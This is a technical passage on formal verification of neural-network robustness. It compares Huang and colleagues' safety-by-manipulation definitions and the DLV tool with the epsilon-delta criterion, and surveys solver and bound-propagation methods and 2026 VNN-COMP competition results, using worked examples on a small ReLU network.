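The ladders with a step of 0.4 are covering, because the boxes around the nine points extend to x2 = −0.3 and so contain the whole strip of class 2. They still miss the class change, because the network is run only on the nine points and none of them lies in the strip. The table shows that the step of 0.6 exposes the change with the same number of points, so a shorter step is not always better. Halving a step is safer than shortening it by an arbitrary amount, since the new grid keeps all the old points.

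The definition uses only whether V is zero, because the size of a positive value is not very informative. For example, with a step of 0.2, a ladder can zigzag between the rows x2 = 0.1 and x2 = −0.1 and change class 13 times, although the region contains only one boundary.

### General safety implies safety with respect to manipulations

Huang and colleagues state two theorems relating the properties but give no proofs. By Theorem 1, the easy direction, a network that is generally safe for x and η is also safe with respect to any set of manipulations.

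By definition, every point of a ladder lies in η. General safety means that the classifier assigns every point of η the same class as x. So no step of any ladder changes the class, and V = 0.

The theorem holds for every set of manipulations that can produce complete and covering ladders, not strictly for "any set of manipulations". A set containing only moves to the right, for example, has no covering ladders, so the definition of safety can't apply to it.

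By Theorem 1, if the search finds a ladder that reaches a point with a different class, that point lies in η and the network is not generally safe. When η lies in a hidden layer, the point is an activation, and there may be no input in the original region that produces it.

### The converse and minimal manipulations

The step of 0.4 shows that the converse is false in general. By Theorem 2, it holds when all the manipulations in the set are minimal, so a network that is safe with respect to such a set is also generally safe.

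A manipulation from a to m(a) is minimal if no point in its box has a class different from the classes of both a and m(a). The paper describes a non-minimal manipulation as one that can be split into two steps at such a point. We have to allow splits anywhere in the box, not only at points that Δ can reach. Otherwise a search with a single step length could never split a step, and all its steps would count as minimal.

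A minimal step may change the class, for instance from class 1 to class 2, but running the network on both endpoints reveals the change. Minimality rules out steps that start and end in class 1 but pass over a patch of class 2, which checking the endpoints would miss.

Suppose that all the manipulations are minimal and that V = 0 for a complete and covering set of ladders. Let z be any point of η.

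1. Because the ladders are covering, z lies in the box of some step from a ladder point a to m(a).
2. Because they are complete, some ladder takes this step or has already visited m(a). No ladder changes class, so a and m(a) both have the class of x.
3. The step is minimal and its ends have the same class, so every point in its box has that class too, including z.

Since z was any point of η, the network is generally safe.

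The proof has a gap at the edge of the region, as the example with a step of 0.4 shows. In item 2, a ladder can take the step to m(a) only if m(a) lies in η. In the small network, the boxes that reach into the strip of class 2 belong to steps that start at x2 = 0.1 and end at x2 = −0.3, outside the square. These steps are minimal because they start in class 1 and end in class 2, and with only two classes (counting ties as class 1), no point between the ends can have a third class. Running the network at the endpoint would reveal the change of class, but a ladder cannot include that point. So the network is not generally safe, even though every relevant manipulation is minimal and V is 0.

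Counting the class at the end of a step that leaves the region would not fix the definitions, because Theorem 1 would then fail. For example, general safety holds in the smaller square of radius 0.4, but a step of 0.4 down from (1, 0.1) also leaves this square and ends in class 2. The search would therefore report a violation in a region that has none.

Choosing steps that fit the region fixes this, because the boxes lying wholly inside η then cover it. Steps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 fit the square of radius 0.6, and the class change is found with all three. Huang and colleagues' tool, DLV, meets this requirement by defining the region where its search begins as a whole number of steps in each direction. The definitions don't state this requirement, so anyone who chooses η and Δ by hand should check it.

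Steps that fit can still fail to be minimal. In one of the paper's examples, a network classifies points in the plane by whether they lie above or below a curve. The network has three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units each and is more than 99% accurate. At the input (3.59, 1.11), the region extends 1.0 in each direction and the step is also 1.0. The search visits nine points, including the corners of the region and the midpoint of each side, and finds the same class at all of them. But the class changes between these points, so at least one of the diagonal steps must cross a patch of the other class and return to the original one, which means it is not minimal. Huang and colleagues use this failure to motivate moving the search to a hidden layer.

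### Why minimality cannot be checked in practice

Huang and colleagues say that computing minimal manipulations is impractical and that deciding whether a given set is minimal is generally intractable for a deep network. The difficulty comes from the definition. If both ends of a step have the class of x, the step is minimal exactly when every point in its box has that class, which is general safety for the box. Confirming minimality would therefore require solving the original problem for every box, and the ladders would be unnecessary if we could do that.

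The paper claims that the method is guaranteed to find adversarial examples in the region if the manipulations are minimal. Without that condition, a "safe" result from a finite search means only that the visited points have the same class. The search is then unsound for verifying general safety, but it is still sound for verifying safety with respect to the chosen manipulations, which depends only on the visited points.

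For digital images, the search can in principle visit every image in η. An 8-bit pixel takes only whole values from 0 to 255, so if the search changes pixels one unit at a time, no image lies between two neighbouring points. The class might still change at a brightness of 100.5, but no 8-bit image has that brightness. Huang and colleagues rely on this when they write that increasingly fine manipulations can rule out adversarial examples in discrete spaces.

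They also call such a search impractical. If each of 784 pixels may go up by one unit, down by one unit or stay the same, η contains 3^784 images, or about 10^374. The argument also doesn't apply to hidden layers, because their values are real numbers with no natural unit, so a step size of 1 there is arbitrary.

Huang's later slides, *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, express the same gap as a difference between two distances. The maximum safe radius is the distance from x to the nearest input that gets a different class. The finite maximum safe radius is the distance to the nearest such input that the search can reach with a given step. It is never smaller than the true radius, because it is a minimum over fewer points. Around (1, 0.5), the true radius is 0.5. A step of 0.2 gives 0.6 and a step of 0.4 gives 0.8, so a coarse search makes the network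 look safer than it is. To limit the error, Huang replaces minimality with a checkable condition on Lipschitz constants.

### Comparison with the epsilon-delta criterion

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, gives a general definition of local robustness that covers both properties. A network is locally robust at x if no allowed change to x produces an output in a target set, which may depend on x. This is class invariance when the target set contains all the other classes, and the epsilon-delta criterion when it contains all outputs more than δ away from the output at x.

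(Seshia and colleagues also write Δ for the set of allowed changes, and each change applies to x once. For Huang and colleagues, Δ is a set of steps that the search applies repeatedly.)

| | Epsilon-delta criterion | General safety | Safety with respect to manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must stay fixed | the outputs, to within δ | the class | the class |
| At which points | every input within ε of x | every point of η | the points that the ladders visit |
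| Shape of the region | a ball in the chosen norm | any set containing the activation of x | any such set that the steps can cover |
| Layer of the region | input | input or hidden | input or hidden |
| What the user chooses | ε, δ and two norms | η | η and Δ |

The freedom to choose the shape of η matters because distance in a norm doesn't always match how similar two images look to a person. Shifting a photograph one pixel sideways can change many pixel values a lot, so a ball large enough to contain the shifted photograph would also contain many images that look nothing like the original. General safety allows η to be just the set of small shifts. Seshia and colleagues describe a related property, semantic invariance, which divides the possible inputs into groups and requires one output for each group. Their example is a car detector whose answer should not change when the objects in an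 image move or change size. The assumption behind η is in effect that the whole region belongs to one such group.

A set of shifts is awkward to explore by searching with ladders, though, because it has no volume in the space of all images and the search uses boxes that must surround each point on all sides. The freedom to choose η applies mainly to general safety.

General safety for a hidden layer is unusual because it relates values in the middle of the network to the output class. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 39 works on robustness verification, describes most properties of networks as input-output properties, which relate a network's inputs to its outputs.

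Such a result applies to an input region only if the hidden region contains the activations of every input in it. Safety for the hidden region then implies safety for the input region, because every one of those inputs passes through the hidden region. But an input region can be safe even when the hidden region is unsafe. In the small network the hidden values equal the scores, so for the inputs within 0.4 of (1, 0.5) they again range from 0.7 to 2.3 and from 0 to 1.3. The smallest box in the hidden layer that contains them all also contains (0.7, 1.3), which has class 2 and makes the hidden region unsafe. The only input that produces this activation is (1, −0.3), which is outside the square, so the input region is still safe. Huang and colleagues therefore require that any counterexample from a hidden layer be checked to see whether some input in the original region produces it.

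### When one property implies the other

By the 2δ rule, a network that meets the criterion with a large enough margin assigns every input within ε of x the same class as x. The network is then generally safe for any input region η inside the ε-ball around x, whatever its shape, and by Theorem 1 it is also safe with respect to any valid manipulations that cover η.

Without the condition on the margin, neither the criterion nor general safety implies the other, as in the example of the handwritten 7s. In the small network, the input (1, 0.1) meets the criterion with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.4, but one step of 0.2 down changes the class to 2, so both kinds of safety fail. Around (1, 0.5), the class stays the same throughout the square of radius 0.4, but the first score rises by up to 0.8, which violates the criterion with δ = 0.4.

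Safety with respect to manipulations is the weakest of the three. It does not limit the scores, even at the points that the search visits, and without minimality it allows the class to change anywhere else in η. To extend the result to the rest of η, a verifier needs a bound on how much the network's output can change between the visited points. The criterion provides this bound if we can prove that it holds around every visited point and that the margin there exceeds 2δ. If the visited points also all have the class of x, and the balls of radius ε around them together cover η, then the network is generally safe, and we do not need to prove that any manipulation is minimal.

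## Checking the epsilon-delta criterion with solvers and bounds

A verifier can prove the epsilon-delta criterion around an input x by looking for a violation and showing that none exists. The scores at x are known numbers, since running the network once gives them. With L∞ on the outputs, an input x′ within ε of x violates the criterion if at least one score i satisfies

f_i(x′) > f_i(x) + δ or f_i(x′) < f_i(x) − δ

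A network with m scores has 2m of these inequalities. A class change has only m − 1, one for each rival j of the predicted class c:

f_j(x′) ≥ f_c(x′)

For an ACAS Xu network, which has five outputs, the verifier must rule out 10 inequalities to prove the epsilon-delta criterion and 4 to prove the safety property, counting a tie as a change of class. For a classifier with a thousand classes, the numbers are 2,000 and 999.

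The small network's scores at (1, 0.5) are 1.5 and 0.5. With ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.6 around this point, the four possible violations are y1 > 2.1, y1 < 0.9, y2 > 1.1 and y2 < −0.1. The only possible class change is y2 ≥ y1. Each violation concerns one score, while the class change compares two scores at the same input.

The solver also needs the condition that x′ lies within ε of x. Under L∞, this is a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. Katz and colleagues note that linear constraints and ReLUs can also express L1 distance, because the absolute value of t is ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

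### Searching over ReLU cases

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. The network is linear within each combination of these states, so a linear programming solver can quickly decide whether any input that produces a given combination satisfies a given inequality. The simplest complete method tries every combination. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so this method could require solving 2^300, or about 10^90, linear programs.

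Many ReLUs cannot change state within a small region, which removes most of these combinations. In the small network at ε = 0.3, x1 + x2 lies between 0.9 and 2.1, so the first ReLU is always active. x1 − x2 lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so the second can be active or inactive, which leaves two cases instead of four.

*Reluplex* (2017) presents a solver that tries to avoid splitting into cases. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver lets the input and output of a ReLU temporarily violate the ReLU constraint and corrects them later. *DeepSafe* (2017) attributes the method's speed to postponing these corrections, since the solver can often disregard many of the ReLU constraints, which cause most of the difficulty.

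Suppose we use such a solver to check whether y2 ≥ y1 is possible in the ε = 0.3 square. The solver initially treats h2 as a free variable, without requiring it to equal ReLU(x1 − x2). The input (0.7, 0.2) with h2 = 1 then satisfies every linear constraint, since y1 is 0.9 and y2 is 1. But x1 − x2 is 0.5, so h2 should be 0.5, and lowering it to that value puts y2 below y1. Moving to (1.2, 0.2) instead raises x1 − x2 to 1 to match h2, but also raises y1 to 1.4.

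When repairs like these keep failing, the solver splits the ReLU into two cases. If the ReLU is active, y2 ≥ y1 requires x2 ≤ 0, which lies outside the square. If it is inactive, y2 is 0 and y1 is at least 0.9. Neither case allows y2 ≥ y1 within the square, so the class never changes there.

Marabou is a successor to Reluplex. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it began as a from-scratch re-implementation of the same procedure, with its own linear programming engine. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, combines the search over ReLU states with clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of states proves impossible, the solver records the conflict and skips other combinations that contain it.

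Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check the epsilon-delta criterion itself on one ACAS Xu network. They chose five arbitrary inputs, fixed ε at 0.018 and tried three values of δ. These are the results and the running times on one machine:

| Input | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | violated, 5 s | violated, 7,548 s | proved, 38,161 s |
| 2 | proved, 1,272 s | proved, 989 s | proved, 747 s |
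| 3 | proved, 460 s | proved, 480 s | proved, 400 s |
| 4 | violated, 17 s | proved, 774 s | proved, 512 s |
| 5 | proved, 1,479 s | proved, 1,115 s | proved, 934 s |

For the first input, queries were slow when δ was close to the smallest value that works, which is between 0.02 and 0.03. At 0.01 the solver found a violation in five seconds, but close to the limit it needed two hours to find one and more than ten hours to prove that there was none. The 2m inequalities are independent, so separate machines can check them. Five machines cut the ten-hour proof to about two and a half hours.

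A solver of this kind determines whether a property holds for a given ε and δ. To find the largest ε for which it holds, Katz and colleagues suggest a binary search, which halves the remaining range with each query. The same method can find the smallest δ.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of any of them.

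The search for a violation is in NP, although the original argument for this had a gap. It used the violating input as the solution to be checked. Sälzer and Lange point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that this input consists of real numbers, and the argument did not show that they can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. They use the list of ReLU states instead. Once the list is given, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The whole problem therefore takes polynomial time if we fix a limit on the number of ReLUs, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs rather than the infinitely many inputs.

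To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, researchers translate logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, called 3SAT, is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Let inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

is 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Adding up one such ReLU per clause counts the false clauses. Anyone who can find an input where the total is 0 has solved the puzzle.

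A network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, so the translation needs a part that rules them out. In the original proof, that part accepted every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½, which is 0 only when a is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues had by then repaired their own proof in a slightly different way. The problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of Sälzer and Lange's paper, shows that it also stays NP-hard for networks whose only activation function is ReLU.

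Wurm proves that, for ReLU networks and L∞ distance, finding a violation is NP-complete and proving that there is none is co-NP-complete. The proof covers class invariance and the epsilon-delta criterion, including the criterion's global form, so neither property is fundamentally easier to check than the other in the worst case. The argument that finding a violation is in NP fails for L2 distance because the constraints are no longer linear.

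Computer scientists generally believe that co-NP-complete problems have no certificates that are always short and quick to check. This helps explain why a counterexample is much easier to trust than a proof. Some tools can still write proofs for another program to check, and Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a long-term goal for the annual competition.

### Interval propagation

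Bounding methods compute a range that is certain to contain every output the network can produce in the region, rather than searching for a violating input. They then check whether that range contains a violation. A Lipschitz constant is one source of such a range. The range may be too wide to prove the property, even when the property holds.

Interval propagation is the cheapest of these methods. It carries a lowest and a highest value for each number through the network, layer by layer. For the small network at ε = 0.3:

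1. The input x1 lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and x2 between 0.2 and 0.8.
2. Adding the two lowest values and the two highest gives 0.9 to 2.1 for x1 + x2. For x1 − x2, the lowest value is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 and the highest is 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1.
3. Applying ReLU to both ends of each range gives 0.9 to 2.1 for y1 and 0 to 1.1 for y2.

These ranges exclude all four violations, so they prove the criterion with δ = 0.6, which is also the smallest δ that works. But the lowest y1 minus the highest y2 is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the intervals alone cannot rule out that the network chooses class 2.

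The same interval calculation is exact for the epsilon-delta criterion but inconclusive for class invariance. The criterion limits the change in each score separately, and here the intervals give the exact ranges of y1 and y2. Class invariance depends on how the scores change together, and, as in the 0.4 square, no single input gives both the lowest y1 and the highest y2. While the second ReLU is active, raising x1 raises both scores equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged, but this relationship is lost when each score's range is computed separately.

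The criterion loses this advantage under other norms. With the L1 norm on the outputs, the smallest δ at ε = 0.3 is also 0.6, but the ranges allow both scores to move by 0.6 at once, so they prove only δ = 1.2.

It can also lose the advantage in deeper networks, where a single score combines hidden values that depend on the same inputs. Suppose the small network had another output, y3 = h1 − h2. At (1, 0.5) it equals 1, and within ε = 0.3 it stays between 0.4 and 1.6, so δ = 0.6 is enough. Intervals give a range from −0.2 to 2.1, which proves only δ = 1.2. This overestimate can build up from layer to layer in a deep network.

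Sampling would give narrower ranges, but they can be too narrow. SobolBox, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, uses sampling and optimisation to search for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if the values it finds don't violate it. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound, because the search may miss a more extreme output. On a benchmark of image generators, it gave two incorrect answers out of 21.

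### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how values depend on the inputs. The CROWN family of methods does this with two straight lines for every undecided ReLU, one that is never below it and one that is never above it. If z is the input of a ReLU and lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

α × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The method then works as follows:

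1. Compute a range for the input of every ReLU, for example with intervals. A ReLU that is always active passes its input on, and one that is always inactive outputs 0.
2. Write the quantity to bound, such as y1 − y2, in terms of the last hidden layer.
3. Replace each undecided ReLU by whichever line keeps the bound valid, and repeat layer by layer until only the inputs remain.
4. Find the lowest value of the resulting linear formula. Over a box this is easy, because each input simply goes to one end of its range.

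In the small network at ε = 0.3, only h2 is undecided, with l = −0.1 and u = 1.1. Since we subtract h2, a lower bound on the gap needs the upper line, which is (11/12) × (x1 − x2 + 0.1). So

y1 − y2 ≥ (x1 + x2) − (11/12) × (x1 − x2 + 0.1)

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.7, 0.2), where it equals 0.35. The gap is therefore always positive, which proves the class invariance that interval bounds could not establish. The true minimum gap is 0.4, so the bound obtained with the line is 0.05 too low.

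The slope α affects bounds that use the lower line. For the lowest value of y2, α = 0 gives the correct answer of 0, while α = 1 gives −0.1. In a large network, the best slope for one ReLU depends on the slopes for the others, so α-CROWN adjusts them all by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, though a poor choice makes it looser.

CORA and PyRAT keep the dependence on the inputs in a different form. They use zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If x1 = 1 + 0.3a and x2 = 0.5 + 0.3b, then (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 1 + 0.6b. The unknown a cancels out, and the difference is at least 0.4.

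Semidefinite bounds also relate pairs of neurons. The conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h × (h − z) = 0 together describe h = ReLU(z) exactly, but the third contains products of variables, which make the problem hard. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products would be. The bounds can be tighter than those of methods that relax each ReLU separately. But the matrix has a row and a column for every neuron, so 10,000 neurons need 100 million entries. None of the descriptions of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition lists the technique.

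### Branch and bound

When a bound is too weak, a verifier can divide the problem into parts and bound each part separately. This is branch and bound, and the strongest current tools combine it with linear relaxation:

1. Bound the gap over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the property holds.
2. If not, look for a counterexample, usually with an ordinary attack. If one turns up, the property fails.
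3. Otherwise choose an undecided ReLU and consider its active and inactive states as two separate problems.
4. Bound the gap in each part, drop the parts where it is positive, and split the rest again.

The property holds once no parts are left. The network has finitely many ReLUs to split on, so the process must end if the tool solves each fully split part exactly, but the tool may run out of time long before that.

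At ε = 0.3, intervals gave a lower bound of −0.2 for the gap in the small network. Splitting on whether h2 is active automates the argument made by hand for the 0.4 square. The gap is at least 0.9 in the inactive part, where y2 is 0, and at least 0.4 in the active part, where the gap simplifies to 2 × x2. Both bounds are positive, so the class stays the same throughout the square. The simplification is essential because a tool that kept separate ranges for y1 and y2 would still get −0.2 in the active part.

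Linear relaxation didn't need a split at this distance, but it does at ε = 0.45, where its lower bound on the gap is −0.1. Splitting on h2 raises the bound to 0.6 for the inactive part and 0.1 for the active part, so the gap is positive in both.

A verifier can also split the inputs. If we divide the ε = 0.3 square at x1 = 1, plain intervals give a gap of at least 0.1 in each half, which is enough for a proof. Dividing it at x2 = 0.5 instead leaves the bound for the lower half at −0.2. Tools choose where to split by rules of thumb. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs. Halving all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network produces 32 boxes, but halving all 3,072 values of a small colour image would produce 2^3072. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones.

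Each split adds a condition on the inputs, and the tool gets tighter bounds if it uses that condition. In the inactive part, the extra output y3 = h1 − h2 equals x1 + x2, which can be as high as 2.1 over the whole square. But this ReLU is inactive only if x1 ≤ x2, so x1 + x2 is at most 2 × x2, which is at most 1.6. With this tighter bound, the split proves the criterion for y3 with δ = 0.6. β-CROWN automates this step by adding a suitable multiple of each split condition to the formula being bounded.

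The tool α,β-CROWN combines the tuned slopes with these split conditions and processes many parts at once on a graphics processor. It also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that every real solution satisfies but some relaxed ones do not. For smaller networks, it can use a mixed-integer solver, which represents each ReLU's state with a variable that must be 0 or 1.

Undecided ReLUs make verification slow, so two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's ReluSplitter creates test problems by rewriting a network so that ReLUs with a fixed state become undecided, without changing any output. In the 2026 competition, two tools solved all 120 problems in this benchmark, while PyRAT solved 78.3% and Bright, another branch-and-bound tool, solved 68.3%.

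### Two copies for the global form

In the global form of the criterion, both inputs can lie anywhere in the region D, so Katz and colleagues encode the criterion with two copies of the network. Each copy receives one of the inputs, and linear constraints keep the inputs within ε of each other. A violation is a pair of these inputs for which some score differs by at least δ.

The second copy doubles the number of variables and ReLUs, which in the worst case squares the number of combinations. The larger domain also adds combinations, because fewer ReLUs stay in one state throughout D. In the small network, a local query at ε = 0.3 has one undecided ReLU and two combinations, while a global query over the whole plane has four undecided ReLUs and up to 16 combinations. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could use Reluplex to check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global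 robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

Computing a separate range for each copy's scores is of little use here, because it ignores how close the two inputs are. Suppose D is the square where both input coordinates lie between 0 and 2. The first score then ranges from 0 to 4 in each copy, so interval bounds allow the two copies' scores to differ by up to 4. But for inputs within 0.2 of each other, the scores can differ by at most 0.4. A useful bound requires tracking the difference between the copies through the layers. Wurm's encoding links the inputs explicitly by feeding x to the first copy and x plus an offset to the second, with ReLUs keeping each coordinate of the offset between −ε and ε.

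Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's standard file format, was released in 2026 and can describe queries that involve several networks or several runs of one network, which earlier versions could not. The 2026 competition included two new benchmarks, "isomorphic" and "monotonic", which are built from ACAS Xu networks and available only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of them, but the names suggest comparisons between networks or between inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 problems in the two benchmarks. Such results are encouraging for the global form, but ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, and the competition has no benchmark described as testing global robustness of an image classifier.

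### How far current tools reach

The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in its regular track, with 3,373 queries on 467 networks, and six more in an extended track. The 2025 competition was smaller, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each 2026 team chose one of three rented machines of equal cost, and most picked one with a 24 GB graphics card.

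α,β-CROWN came first. It solved 3,164 of the regular queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, and none of its answers incurred a penalty. PyRAT followed with 2,679. A single benchmark of small text classifiers supplies almost a third of all the queries, so these totals say less than the results for individual benchmarks.

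SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives an idea of what splitting adds. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting if the bounds are too weak. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. The comparison makes plain relaxation look weaker than it is, because the designers of several image benchmarks had already removed queries that CROWN could settle.

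In the table, benchmarks marked "class" test whether the class can change within a region, and those marked "value" test whether an output stays within set limits. Where the organisers give no time limit per query, the time shown is the benchmark's total time limit divided by the number of queries.

| Benchmark | Checks | Parameters | Queries | Time per query | Best share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
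| safeNLP, text classifiers | class | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% |
| CORA, small image classifiers | class | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 30 s | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100, images in 100 classes | class | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet, images in 200 classes | class | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 89.0% |
| VGGNet16, large image classifier | class | 138 million | 18 | 20 min | 100% |
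| Traffic signs, binarised networks | class | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 8 min | 80.0% |
| ViT, small vision transformers | class | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 61.5%, or 100% (see below) |
| cGAN, image generators | value | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 17 min | 95.2% |
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | value | 203,000 | 60 | 15 min | 100% |
| Collins RUL, equipment wear | value | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 6 min | 100% |
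| ml4acopf, power grids | value | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 10 min | 98.6% |

None of Ladner and colleagues' benchmarks applies the epsilon-delta criterion to a classifier's scores. The most similar ones are among the "value" benchmarks. In cGAN, a network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimates the distance from the picture. The inputs vary within small ranges, and the estimate must stay within a slightly wider range around the requested value. LinearizeNN compares a controller's output with a linear formula and allows a fixed margin of error. The Collins networks predict how long an aircraft component will last, and some queries change between 2 and 16 of their inputs by 5% to 40%.

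Tools solved nearly all of the "value" queries, but this doesn't show that limits on outputs are easier to verify than predicted classes, because the networks' input sizes differ and the benchmark designers chose how difficult to make the queries. The cGAN networks have five inputs and LinearizeNN has four, whereas a CIFAR-100 image has 3,072.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. On VGGNet16, the largest network, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries, some of which change only one pixel. It solved only 61.5% of the queries on the vision transformers, which are about two thousand times smaller but contain operations such as softmax that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. On the traffic sign networks, where most weights are either 1 or −1, it found 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any property.

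The tool ACT reported that all 200 transformer queries hold. This result calls for caution because the benchmark's designers had removed almost every image for which an attack succeeded, so a program that always returned "holds" would also have scored close to 100%. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and even α,β-CROWN received one, on SoundnessBench. Rounding errors can also make a sound method give a wrong answer.

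Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, tests tools on problems with known answers. It translates 100 random 3SAT puzzles, half of which have a solution, into networks, using the kind of translation that proves verification NP-hard. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly. The networks have at most 100 inputs and 35,000 parameters, so tools can evidently solve such problems at this size despite NP-completeness.

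The best tools can still fail on classifiers trained to be verifiable. For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method for making them verifiable, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. The benchmark consists of 60 queries chosen to cover a range of difficulty. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63.3% of them, more than any other tool.

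Those timeouts can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Two of the six classifiers learned the same task, CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, but differ in width. The tool proved the narrower network robust on 66.04% of the images and timed out on 6.58%. It proved the wider one robust on 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. If both networks are robust on all the images that timed out, the true figures are 72.62% for the narrower network and 74.61% for the wider one, which makes the wider network more robust.

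## Checking the safety property by layer-by-layer search

Huang and colleagues check the safety property with a tool called DLV (Deep Learning Verification). It visits points one at a time and looks for a change of class, whereas the verifiers in the previous section reason about a whole region of inputs at once. DLV searches one layer, carries the region η and the manipulations Δ into the next layer, and searches again. It relies on Z3, a general-purpose solver that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true.

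DLV gives Z3 only the connection between neighbouring layers, never the whole network. This was its main attraction in 2017. Reluplex had handled networks with 300 ReLUs, while the handwritten-digit classifier that Huang and colleagues wanted to check has 630,016. They doubted that encoding the full network could work at practical sizes.

### The algorithm

The user supplies a network, an input x and a starting layer, which can be the input layer or a hidden one. DLV then works through these steps:

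1. Choose a region η around the activation of x in the current layer. After the first layer, this region must cover everything that the previous region can produce.
2. Choose manipulations Δ for the layer. After the first layer, they must be able to reproduce every manipulation used in the previous one.
3. Check whether any ladder, meaning a path of steps inside η, reaches a point with a different class.
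4. If one does, report an adversarial example and stop.
5. If none does, report that the network is safe at x for this region and these manipulations, then repeat from step 1 in the next layer. Stop after the output layer.

Huang and colleagues justify moving the search to deeper layers by the common view that each layer of an image classifier turns the images into a form in which the classes are easier to separate. Their example is the network that classifies points as above or below a curve. The nine-point search in the input layer missed a class change, but in the first hidden layer DLV selected two of the 20 values, let them move by up to 3.6 and 3.52, and found a point of the other class. Repeatedly halving the step in the input layer would also have found one, so the example shows that a finer search helps, but not that it has to take place in a hidden layer.

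### Carrying the region into the next layer

The new region must contain the activation of every point in the old one, so that general safety in the new region implies general safety in the old one.

Huang and colleagues state this condition using a function that maps each layer back to the one before it, and they suggest using the inverse of the layer's own function. But a ReLU layer has no inverse. In the small network, for example, the inputs (0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.4) both produce the hidden activation (0.7, 0). The condition still works if the backward map returns every point that produces a given activation.

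To find the region, DLV starts with a box centered on the activation of x and widens it equally on both sides until Z3 confirms that the condition holds. For the input (1, 0.5), the activation is (1.5, 0.5). If η is the square of radius 0.4 around that input, the box spans 0.7 to 2.3 for h1, the same range that interval propagation gives, and −0.3 to 1.3 for h2, where interval propagation gives 0 to 1.3.

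### Refinement by layer and Theorem 3

The manipulations in the next layer must be at least as fine as those in the current layer. A manipulation in the current layer is refinable if a sequence of manipulations in the next layer leads from the activation of its starting point to the activation of its endpoint. If every valid manipulation at every point of the current layer's region is refinable, the next layer's set of manipulations is a "refinement by layer" of the current layer's set.

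By Theorem 3, if the new manipulations are a refinement by layer, then safety with respect to manipulations in the new layer implies the same property in the old layer. Huang and colleagues don't write out a proof in the main text, but the reasoning is short. For any step from a to m(a) in the old layer, some sequence of steps in the new layer connects the activations of these two points. If the search in the new layer finds no class change, then a and m(a) have the same class. Applying this to each step of a ladder that starts at x shows that every point on the ladder has the same class as x.

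The proof works only if the whole sequence stays inside the new region, since ladders never leave it. The definition of refinability doesn't require this, but the formula that DLV passes to Z3 does.

The theorem is useful because it shows that DLV's search never becomes coarser as it goes deeper. A class change that the manipulations can reach in one layer remains reachable in all later layers. The theorem adds no new information about the points DLV visited in the previous layer, since DLV has already searched that layer before it reaches the next.

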